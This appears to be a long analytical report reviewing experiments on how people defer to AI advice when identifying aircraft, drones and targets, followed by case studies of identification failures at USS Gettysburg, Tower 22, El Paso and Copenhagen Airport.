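*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each person classified ten aircraft as friendly or enemy by the shape of their wings and tail, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most cases they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, so it was no better than chance.

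On the easier images, the cadets switched to the AI's answer in about 8% of the cases in which it was wrong, and the public in about 18%. (The paper also gives rates of 3.9% and 9.0%, which are shares of all the easy cases with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right.)

The cadets were also much better at the task, with 77% correct in the practice rounds compared with 52% for the public, which is barely better than guessing. They may have resisted wrong advice because they could see it was wrong. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the difference between the groups, but five practice images are only a rough measure of skill. The public also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets.

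The paper reports "algorithm aversion" in about 45% of cases in both groups, counting anyone who kept their first answer after receiving correct advice. The totals suggest that this includes people whose first answer was already right, so the figure greatly overstates how often people rejected good advice. A more useful finding is that cadets changed their answers about equally often for human and AI advisers, which suggests that they had no particular aversion to machines.

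The public sample came from an earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, which used the same aircraft task. Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) found that people with the least AI background changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with somewhat more background and 16% for those with the most. The researchers' explanation is that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The advice was again random, so changing an answer could correct a mistake or cause one. These rates therefore measure willingness to defer to AI rather than automation bias.

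People deferred far more often in the experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw a series of eight aerial images, each for 0.65 seconds, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. After they identified a target, an AI agreed or disagreed at random. According to the Houston Herald, participants reversed their choice in 58% of disagreements in the first experiment, with 135 people, and 67% in the second, with 423. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. Indifference is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers first showed them pictures of civilians and the aftermath of a drone strike to make the decisions feel serious.

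Part of the gap between 18% and 67% arises because the researchers counted different cases. Holbrook's rate covers only cases in which the AI disagreed with the person, while Kahn's covers all wrong advice, including cases in which the person had already made the same mistake. If participants' first answers were right as often as in the practice rounds, the public gave up roughly a third of their correct answers when the AI contradicted them, and the cadets gave up about one in nine.

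The rest of the gap probably has more to do with the task. In the aircraft experiment, people could compare visible features with a guide. Holbrook's participants had to rely on their memory of an image that had disappeared after less than a second, so they had little to check the AI's answer against. A replayable recording of the radar track or camera picture might therefore help real operators more than a warning not to trust the software, though neither experiment tested this.

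### What repeated errors do to the operator

An aid's errors can affect how people respond when it raises an alarm and when it doesn't. Psychologists use "compliance" for acting on an alarm and "reliance" for taking no action when there is no alarm. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, tested both with 68 people who monitored simulated drones for possible collisions. People complied more with an aid that tended to miss collisions, and relied more on one that tended to raise false alarms.

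This is partly sensible. In the drone example from the threshold section, only 2% of alarms were real, but only about 1 in 100,000 tracks without an alarm was a drone. An operator is therefore right to doubt the alarms and to trust the software when it raises none. But it is a mistake to skip the camera check after an alarm, because even a 2% chance of a real drone justifies checking.

In some earlier experiments, false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. This may be because a false alarm is usually easier to notice than a miss, so it damages people's general opinion of the aid more. When Jackson and colleagues made the two kinds of error equally noticeable, trust fell by similar amounts for both.

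Trust ratings did not reflect the difference in behaviour that Jackson and colleagues found, so a site that only surveys its operators about trust could overlook a serious problem. It should also record how often they act on alarms and how often they examine tracks that have not triggered one. If the site raises its alarm threshold, operators may respond to alarms more readily, but they will also have more reason to look for threats that the software missed.

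### Telling operators how reliable the aid is

The idea of telling operators how reliable an aid is comes from research on combat identification, the task of distinguishing friend from enemy on a battlefield. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands studied people's trust in an automated identification aid, and Neyedli and colleagues continued this work by studying ways to display the aid's reliability. As with IFF, a soldier needs to know how often people who do not answer the aid's signal are enemies. Neyedli is also a researcher on the maritime study, whose third phase will show a confidence value with each suggestion.

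Other experiments suggest that such statements change behaviour more than they improve decisions. Kahn and colleagues described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for the first kind, while the public in that comparison hardly reacted. In the nine-country survey, the better description raised the rate by less than two percentage points. The advice was equally unreliable under both descriptions, so the cadets were following a label unrelated to accuracy, although Kahn and colleagues treat their reaction as a sign of well-calibrated trust. If trained people take such statements seriously, an exaggerated claim from a vendor could do more harm with them than with the public.

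Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested confidence statements that were true. They gave 131 students 25 seconds to choose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each mission. An aid recommended one and was right 75% of the time. About half the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" confident (right 90% of the time) or "somewhat" confident (right 60% of the time).

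Overall, these students did no better than those who saw no confidence statement. When the aid's confidence was high, they accepted more of its correct advice (91% compared with 87%) but rejected less of its wrong advice (64% compared with 74%).

| Aid's confidence | Aid alone | Student plus aid |
|---|---|---|
| Highly confident | 90% correct | 88% correct |
| Somewhat confident | 60% correct | 82% correct |

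The last column follows from the students' acceptance and rejection rates. Their checks did not help when the aid was highly confident, but helped a great deal when it was less confident. An operator with little time should therefore start with the labels that have the lowest confidence scores, provided the scores are calibrated at the operator's site. The operator may still need to check high-confidence labels before anyone fires, because one in ten of them was wrong in the experiment.

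### Explanations

Tatasciore and colleagues also varied how much of the aid's reasoning the students could see. The fuller display showed how the aid had calculated each vehicle's score, including which conditions, such as rain, it had used. With this display, students accepted 91% of the correct advice, compared with 86% without it, but rejected wrong advice about as often (73% compared with 72%). They also made correct decisions about a second faster.

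These rates imply that the students' overall accuracy rose from about 82% to 86%. They had been right 83% of the time in practice missions without any aid, so the aid with the basic display saved them time but did not clearly make them more accurate. The comparison is approximate because they were still learning during practice.

In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, explanations raised accuracy from 62% to 74% when they appeared on a dashboard, and to 71% when a chatbot provided them. But they also made people more likely to abandon a correct first answer when the software was wrong. In those cases, people kept their correct answer 57% of the time without explanations, 29% with the dashboard and 11% with the chatbot. The software made only six mistakes in the test, so these percentages are based on few cases per person, but the drop is large.

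Explanations helped people accept correct advice in both experiments, but made them less likely to resist wrong advice only in Nguyen's. Differences between the tasks may explain this. In the vehicle experiment, students could sometimes see a mistake in the display, such as a missing rain symbol, and they learned after each of 200 missions whether they had been right. Nguyen's participants judged only 20 alerts from complicated network data. The chatbot also turned those data into fluent text, which the researchers think may have discouraged people from checking the evidence. When a drone alarm sounds, an operator can check a picture of the rotor lines, but mostly has to trust a paragraph saying that the radar found them.

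### Deciding first and training on errors

Asking operators for their own answer before they see the software's label should make them look at the evidence. The aircraft and drone-strike experiments both did this, and people still changed correct answers to wrong ones, so answering first is not enough protection. It might still help somewhat, but neither experiment tested this by comparing people who decided first with people who saw the advice immediately.

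Recording a first answer also shows a supervisor where operators and software disagree. If the answer took 10 seconds, 55 of the 65 seconds in the previous section's time budget would be left for checks, but an operator facing ten drones at once would probably have to skip recording a first answer.

The evidence on training is also indirect. West Point teaches its cadets about AI, and they followed wrong advice less often than the public did. However, participants' AI background scores did not predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers controlled for which group each person was in. The cadets' lessons may have helped, but so may their greater skill at the task or the way the academy selects them.

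General lessons about AI also differ from practice with a particular aid's mistakes. A proper test of such practice for a drone detector would show one group gliding gulls and balloons that the software had labelled as drones, while a second group spent the same time on ordinary practice. Researchers would then count the false alarms each group accepted and the correct ones it rejected, because training that shows only the aid's failures could make people too suspicious.

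### From the laboratory to a watch team

The table lists the conditions in most of these experiments, beginning with those closest to real work.

| Experiment | Participants | Share of advice that was correct | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues | 22 Army drone operators | 90% or 70% | Until the alert disappeared |
| Sonar mine detection | 50 students | 69% | Own pace |
| Schulze and colleagues | 35 people, mostly students | No aid | 12 minutes for 30 vessels |
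| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 members of the public | About 50% | 10 or 7 seconds |
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults | About 50% | 10 or 7 seconds |
| Tatasciore and colleagues | 131 students | 75% | 25 seconds |
| Holbrook and colleagues | 558 people | About 50% | 0.65 seconds to see each image |

The biggest difference between these experiments and real work is how often the alarms are correct. At a quiet site, 98% of alarms may be false, and an operator may check dozens before finding a real drone. In Wilson's experiment, at least 70% of the alerts were correct. The cry-wolf effect is therefore likely to be stronger in real work than in these experiments.

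A watch also lasts longer than the cadets' survey, which typically took 12 minutes, and a guard may use the same software for months and learn when it tends to be right or wrong. Guards usually have colleagues to consult, too. The sonar experiment suggests that an aid's errors can change how much people trust a human teammate, but the teammate in that experiment gave programmed answers and could not discuss an image.

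Surveys can reach experienced people more easily, but they measure opinions. In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) asked 66 maritime professionals and students about a collision-avoidance assistant. About half were captains or officers of the watch. Most respondents said the assistant had not changed what they intended to do, and some worried that junior officers would stop thinking for themselves. The assistant was always right, so the survey could not test whether experienced officers would notice a mistake.

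People may also defer to software more than they admit. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, participants often said they did not trust a computer's morals, and none mentioned following its advice blindly. Holbrook's participants, however, reversed most of their choices when a machine disagreed at random. One task involved moral judgement and the other recognising a target, but the contrast is still a good reason to measure what operators do as well as what they say.

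A site can run such a test with its own crew by replaying recorded tracks during an exercise, with the jammers and weapons disconnected. Some of the tracks should carry wrong labels, and the supervisor should record each operator's answer before and after he sees the label. An operator who rejects all 20 wrong labels in a test could still accept up to about 14% of wrong labels in the long run, at 95% confidence.

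## Incidents in which identification failed

Between January 2024 and February 2026, a US cruiser shot down an American fighter, a watch team overlooked a drone that killed three soldiers, border officials reportedly fired a laser at a party balloon, the US military destroyed a US government drone, and an airport closed because of drones that may never have been there. These cases became public because something went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often identification fails, but they are useful for finding out which check was missing.

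### USS Gettysburg: friendly jets taken for missiles

Early on 22 December 2024, American F/A-18 Super Hornets were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The carrier's strike group (the carrier, its aircraft and its escorts) had just made its first attack on the Houthis, an Iran-backed armed group in Yemen. One jet was serving as a tanker and had recently refuelled another. The cruiser USS Gettysburg was responsible for the group's air defence.

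The Houthis had retaliated sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* quotes a US official as saying that the US carrier strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, so the crew had good reason to expect more missiles.

The Navy released a 152-page investigation in December 2025, after blacking out many of its conclusions. According to Air Force Times, the cruiser's screens showed the two jets it later fired on as "unknown" instead of "friendly". The crew then misidentified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile.

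Several systems that could have prevented the shootdown were working badly. IFF, the coded query and reply that identifies friendly aircraft, had been failing on and off for weeks. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists symptoms sailors described, including out-of-date replies and replies that the system did not match with the tracks shared between ships. Link 16, a radio network over which friendly aircraft report their positions, failed completely for about three hours that evening and was unreliable at other times.

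Radar coverage was also poor. The cruiser had reduced the coverage of its main radar so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. An E-2D Hawkeye radar plane overhead also had radar trouble. The poor coverage may have made the jets look more suspicious, because a track that appears late has no history showing where it came from.

The crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed and that IFF and Link 16 were working. The Washington Times (2025) reports that, while the jets were returning, a new watch had taken over in the ship's combat information center, where the crew follows tracks and directs weapons. The new watch did not know about the IFF fault.

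That gap in the handover made a missing reply look like stronger evidence of a hostile aircraft than it was. In the earlier example of 90 friendly and 10 hostile aircraft, 69% of those that did not reply were hostile, because IFF worked on nearly all the friendly ones. If a fault in the ship's own equipment stops all replies from appearing, only 10% of the silent aircraft are hostile, but a team that doesn't know about the fault would still assume 69%. The cruiser's fault came and went, so the right figure would have been somewhere in between, and the share of hostile objects that night was probably different. Even so, this kind of error makes a team more likely to fire on a friendly aircraft.

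Other checks had failed before the jets took off. Some units had not received the air-defence plan for the night, and the commander responsible for air and missile defence had not fully approved it. Gettysburg had taken no part in planning the strike and had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the group. When the group reassigned some of the strike jets to air defence, the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, was surprised enough to call his superiors. The investigators also found that the crew should have recognised the aircraft as friendly from "multiple data points", and that nobody on board challenged the mistake forcefully enough.

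The cruiser Gettysburg fired two SM-2 missiles between 23:25 and 23:26 UTC, one at each of two Super Hornets. The first crew thought the missile was meant for a drone. When it turned towards them, they ejected, and both survived. The second crew saw the explosion, switched on their afterburners and watched the next missile pass one or two aircraft lengths behind them. Gettysburg had also targeted a third Super Hornet, but did not fire at it.

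At 23:25 the strike group's legal adviser noticed friendly tracks where the team had identified a cruise missile. Then somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, the officer running the group's watch, did not order the firing to stop for almost five minutes. TWZ also reports that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

The two launches were at most about a minute apart, so only an order to stop given within seconds could have prevented the second. In US air-defence usage, "hold fire" also means stopping missiles already in flight from reaching the target, if technically possible, so a slightly later order might still have protected the second jet. After that, the delay mainly endangered the third jet and any others still in the air. Pausing fire during a real attack may also let a missile through, which is a reason to agree beforehand who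 can order a pause and on what evidence.

The Navy relieved Hodges in January 2025. The investigators called his decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent" but also found that people at several levels could have prevented it. A Navy officer told TWZ that the IFF fault affected other ships too. By December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the combat system that combines a warship's sensors and controls its weapons. The Navy's short public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), mentions training, teamwork and the lack of forceful backup, but not the equipment.

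Neither that summary nor the press accounts mention a machine-learning classifier. Aegis is highly automated and had software faults, but a fault that keeps IFF replies off the screen is different from a classifier mistaking a jet for a missile. The captain made the decision to fire. The crew's trust in their equipment resembles automation bias, but they are not known to have accepted a machine's suggestion that the jets were missiles.

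### Tower 22: an attacking drone that nobody assessed

Tower 22 is a small US base in Jordan, near the borders with Syria and Iraq. On 28 January 2024, a drone launched by an Iranian-backed militia struck its living quarters, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70 other people. A US surveillance drone was returning to the base at about the same time.

Officials first said that the defenders had mistaken the attacking drone for the returning American one, according to The New York Times' *Mix-Up preceded deadly drone strike in Jordan, U.S. officials say*. Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan* gave a similar account, based on a preliminary report. But about a week later, a defence official said that the base had probably not detected the drone at all because it flew so low, UAS Vision reported.

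The Army's later investigation does not fully support either explanation. The Washington Post (2025) obtained the report, which runs to more than 4,500 pages, although the Army withheld over half of them. At 5:30 a.m., the watch team was following the American drone as it came in to land. A minute later, the radar showed an unknown object approaching from the south, but the team kept its attention and its powerful camera on the American drone. The attacking drone exploded at 5:35.

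The investigators blamed a "failure to interrogate or assess the unidentified aircraft". Team members said they had not seen the drone on their screens, but described two other objects that they took for birds or considered too far away to matter. The radar therefore did detect something, but the team never labelled it "friendly" or "hostile". The American drone may still have contributed by distracting the team as they watched it land, and the investigators thought the militia might have timed the attack for that reason.

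The team did not visually check the unknown track. Assuming the drone flew at 50 metres a second, it was about 12 kilometres away when it appeared. Turning the camera takes about 20 seconds in the power-station example, which would have left the team more than three minutes to warn people.

No one ordered the base to take cover either, although that step did not require certainty. About 90 minutes earlier, an intelligence report had warned that militias were discussing an attack, and the second-in-command had told the team to "stay vigilant". If a needless night in the bunkers is one ten-thousandth as harmful as leaving about 350 people in their beds during an attack, the cost rule supports an order at any probability above about 0.01%. But if the radar showed dozens of unknown objects every night, people would soon stop running to the bunkers, so the team would still need to rule out most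 of the objects by camera.

The report describes a team that was ill-prepared to make quick decisions. Its members were tired and unsure of their roles, and an enlisted leader was in charge instead of an officer. The crew "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions". Its commanders had also turned down the base's requests for a better radar and for a weapon that could shoot drones down. Afterwards the Army shortened the night shift from 12 hours to 8, sent more leaders and increased training. The family of one of the dead learned that four officers faced disciplinary action.

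The base's radars did not classify objects, and investigators listed this as a contributing factor. The base therefore lacked AI threat classification software, and no classifier is known to have mislabelled the drone.

### El Paso: a suspected balloon and a government drone

In early February 2026, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) fired a high-energy laser at an object near Fort Bliss, an army base beside El Paso, Texas. The Pentagon had allowed CBP to use the weapon. The official accounts differ on what the object was and whether the laser hit it.

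| Account | What the object was | What the laser did |
|---|---|---|
| Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy | A Mexican cartel's drone | "The threat has been neutralized" |
| An unnamed official, in NPR (2026) | Apparently a mylar party balloon | Shot it down |
| Associated Press, two weeks later | Not given | Did not hit a target |

ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute over Pentagon laser* (2026) cites a second unnamed source who called the object a balloon. The Associated Press version, carried by Michigan Public (2026), may mean only that the laser did not hit a real drone, or that the shot missed. The balloon is the best-supported explanation, though nobody has published a picture or sensor recording that would settle it.

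Those who fired evidently believed the object was a cartel drone. Their sensor data is not public, and none of the accounts mentions a classifier. A mylar balloon reflects radar well and may drift smoothly, so either a person or a program could have mistaken it for a drone. A camera image should have corrected the mistake, unless the object was too far away.

A separate check between government agencies also failed. Late on 10 February, the FAA closed the airspace around El Paso for a planned ten days, then reopened it within hours. A second NPR report (2026) says the episode seemed to reveal a lack of coordination between the FAA and the Pentagon. According to Senator Duckworth's office (2026), the FAA acted because a Homeland Security agency had used the laser before anyone had completed a safety review. The laser would have been just as dangerous to airliners if the object had been a drone,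 so identifying the object correctly would not have removed the FAA's reason for concern.

About two weeks later, on 25 or 26 February (sources differ), the military shot down a drone belonging to CBP near Fort Hancock, some 50 miles south-east of El Paso. Funk and Toropin (2026) describe the drone as "seemingly threatening". According to the official statement in *Pentagon Used Laser to Mistakenly Take Down CBP Drone* (Quesada, 2026), it was flying in military airspace, far from populated areas.

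That location may explain some of the suspicion, but the statement gives no other reason the drone seemed threatening. The military apparently classified the object correctly but failed to establish whose it was. A shared list of flights or a call to CBP could have prevented the shot. Again, no account attributes the decision to a machine.

The FAA closed more airspace, but OPB's *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that commercial flights were not affected. Three senior Democrats in Congress accused the administration of "sidestepping" a bill to train operators and improve communication between agencies. Five or six days before the second firing, Duffy had said he did not believe there had been a communication failure over the first. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon's Laser Brings Down Its Own Border Drone in Texas* (2026) reports that the Pentagon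 and CBP had told congressional aides they could use the laser without the FAA's prior approval. Even if they were right about the law, the second firing shows that the Pentagon and CBP needed to communicate with each other.

### Copenhagen: an airport closes over possible drones

On the evening of 22 September 2025, an employee at Copenhagen Airport reported two large drones. Within minutes, the authorities closed the airspace to everything except emergency landings. The closure lasted about three hours and, according to Rothe (2025) in *Drones over Copenhagen airport disrupt air traffic*, affected about 20,000 passengers.

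At least part of what people saw was probably an ordinary aircraft. sUAS News' *The Drone That Wasn't* (2026) relays an investigation by the Danish outlet Frihedsbrevet. The employee, who had never seen a drone in real life, had described a square object about 1.5 metres across with a propeller at each corner, and a second object that was smaller and faster. After experts analysed a colleague's phone video of the lights, the police concluded that the large light was a training plane cleared to fly in the area and that the small, zigzagging one was a reflection inside the camera lens. When the employee watched the video again with journalists, she agreed that it could easily show a small aircraft.

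Within three days of the closure, the plane's operator, Copenhagen Airtaxi, confirmed that its school plane had been training nearby at the time (DroneXL, 2025). By then, officials had publicly committed to a different explanation. The day after the closure, police said that a skilled pilot had flown two or three large drones over the airport (Associated Press, *Danish police investigate after drones flew over Copenhagen Airport for hours*, 2025). The prime minister called the incident the most serious attack so far on Denmark's critical infrastructure (Burke and Silk, *Denmark PM*, 2025).

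The police closed their investigation in June 2026 without identifying any suspects. They could neither confirm drone activity nor rule it out (Jeppesen and Rasmussen's *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown* (2026)). The lead investigator, Søren Thomassen, said that some witness statements and isolated radar echoes remained unexplained (Omni's *Danska drönarlarm varken bekräftade eller avfärdade* (2026)). The training plane therefore explains the video and probably the first report, but not every observation that night. According to the headline of Poulsen's *Dronerne over Københavns Lufthavn* (2026), the police regretted their wording about drones.

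The training plane had clearance, so controllers should have been able to look up its position and compare it with the direction of the lights. This was the most important check, and it is not clear whether anyone did it before the airspace was closed. Closing the airspace for a few minutes while they checked would have been easy to defend. The first report came from a person looking at the sky, and there is no sign that a machine classifier had any part in it.

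The police avoided a worse mistake by choosing not to shoot at the supposed drones, since the airport was full of passengers and aircraft.

### How one report prompts others

After the first alarm in Copenhagen, the authorities sent up a helicopter to look for the drones. Another airport employee mistook the helicopter for a drone, so the response to the first report led to a second that seemed to support it.

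Other alarms followed across Denmark. Aalborg's airport closed two days later (Camino Gonzalez (2025), in *Denmark*). After sightings at military sites, the government banned civilian drone flights for most of a week (Silk (2025), in *Denmark bans civil drones after more sightings*). The ban made real drones easier to judge, since hobbyists were no longer supposed to fly, but people could still mistake planes and stars for drones.

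The Danish armed forces sent out extra soldiers to watch for drones. Forsvarskommandoen's *Resume af evaluering af Forsvarets indsats ifm. luftobservationer* (2026), an evaluation by the military command, records nearly 200 reports from its own units between 22 September and 6 October. Reports increased while the extra surveillance was in place. The command did not have a clear picture of normal drone activity over its bases, so it could not easily tell whether there were more drones or only more people watching for them.

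This effect can be large. Suppose a base has 4 sentries, and each mistakes an ordinary light for a drone once every 20 nights. The base gets one false report every five nights. If it posts 40 sentries, and each makes the mistake once every 4 nights because they expect drones, it gets 10 false reports a night. That is 50 times as many, even with no drones present. The reports are not independent evidence, because all 40 sentries have heard the same warning.

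The armed forces made matters worse by at first heading their reports "drone incident" even when nobody had confirmed a drone. On 29 September they changed the heading to "report of air observation", and the next day they began using a new method to assess how likely each object was to be a drone. The evaluation says that not all the objects were drones and that one may have been a glider, but it concludes from soldiers' observations and technical information that several were. The police were less certain. When the broadcaster TV 2 asked all 12 police districts, eight had reached a conclusion, and none of those eight could establish that there had been illegal drones (B.T.'s *Medie* (2026)).

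The most serious dispute is over the Borris training area, where soldiers fired 43 rifle shots at a supposed drone on 28 September. According to the military command, a flight-tracking service showed an airliner at 2,800 metres shortly after 20:05. Soldiers then saw another object at an estimated 150 to 200 metres and fired at about 20:20, when no relevant aircraft were overhead. The sky was clear and the shooters were experienced. But Militarnyi's *Hybrid War Against Ourselves* reports that journalists at the broadcaster DR matched the soldiers' description with a Norwegian airliner.

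The timing of the shots would show which of the two accounts is right. *Copenhagen airport closure due to reported drone activity*, a discussion thread on the forum Metabunk, relays a TV 2 report that residents wrote at 20:09 about shots at a plane and heard none later. This is second-hand and needs confirming, but if correct, it would put the shots close to the time the airliner passed. The soldiers' estimate of height cannot settle the question, because a person cannot judge an object's distance well in the dark without knowing its size. An airliner with a 28-metre wingspan at 2,800 metres looks as wide as a 1.75-metre drone at 175 metres.

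### What better classification could have changed

| Case | Type of error | Check that was missing or failed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS Gettysburg | False alarm: friendly jets taken for missiles | IFF, Link 16, handover between watches, a prompt order to stop | One jet destroyed, another narrowly missed |
| Tower 22 | Miss: an unknown track that nobody assessed | Camera check, order to take cover | Three dead, more than 70 wounded |
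| El Paso, first firing | Probable false alarm: a balloon taken for a drone | Closer look, safety review | Airspace closed for hours |
| El Paso, second firing | False alarm: a government drone taken for a threat | Shared flight list or a call to CBP | Drone destroyed, more airspace closed |
| Copenhagen | Probable false alarm in the first report, the rest unresolved | Comparison with known air traffic | Airport closed for about three hours, more alarms |

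Tower 22 is the strongest case for better classification. A radar that labelled the track "possible drone" and sounded an alarm might have drawn the team's attention away from the landing, and four minutes was enough time for many people to reach a bunker. It would have needed a low false-alarm rate, because the team was already dismissing objects as birds. The team would still have needed a weapon to shoot the drone down and a rule on who was allowed to wake the base.

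A classifier might have helped on Gettysburg too. A jet slowing to land on a carrier usually flies much more slowly than an anti-ship missile, and radar measures speed. Recognising the aircraft as a fighter jet would almost have been enough to identify it as friendly, because the Houthis were attacking with missiles and drones. But the classifier would have relied on the same radar, whose coverage the ship had just reduced. The crew would also have had to believe the classifier's label, even though they thought every friendly jet had landed.

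At El Paso, a classifier trained on balloons might have prevented the first firing. It would not have helped in the second, because the target was a drone, and labelling it as one with more confidence could have made the shot more likely. Only information about who owned the drone could have changed that decision.

In Copenhagen, matching a camera or radar recording with air traffic data could have identified the training plane within minutes. Software could do the matching, but a simple comparison of positions would be enough. A sharper recording than the colleague's phone video might also have helped the police explain more of the observations.

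The Danish reports could also cause problems for future classifiers. If a developer used all 200 as examples of drones, the training data would mislabel aircraft and perhaps a glider. If a base used them to estimate how common drones are, it would set its alarm threshold too low and get still more false alarms. Anyone who reuses such records should use only the confirmed identifications and label the other cases "unknown".
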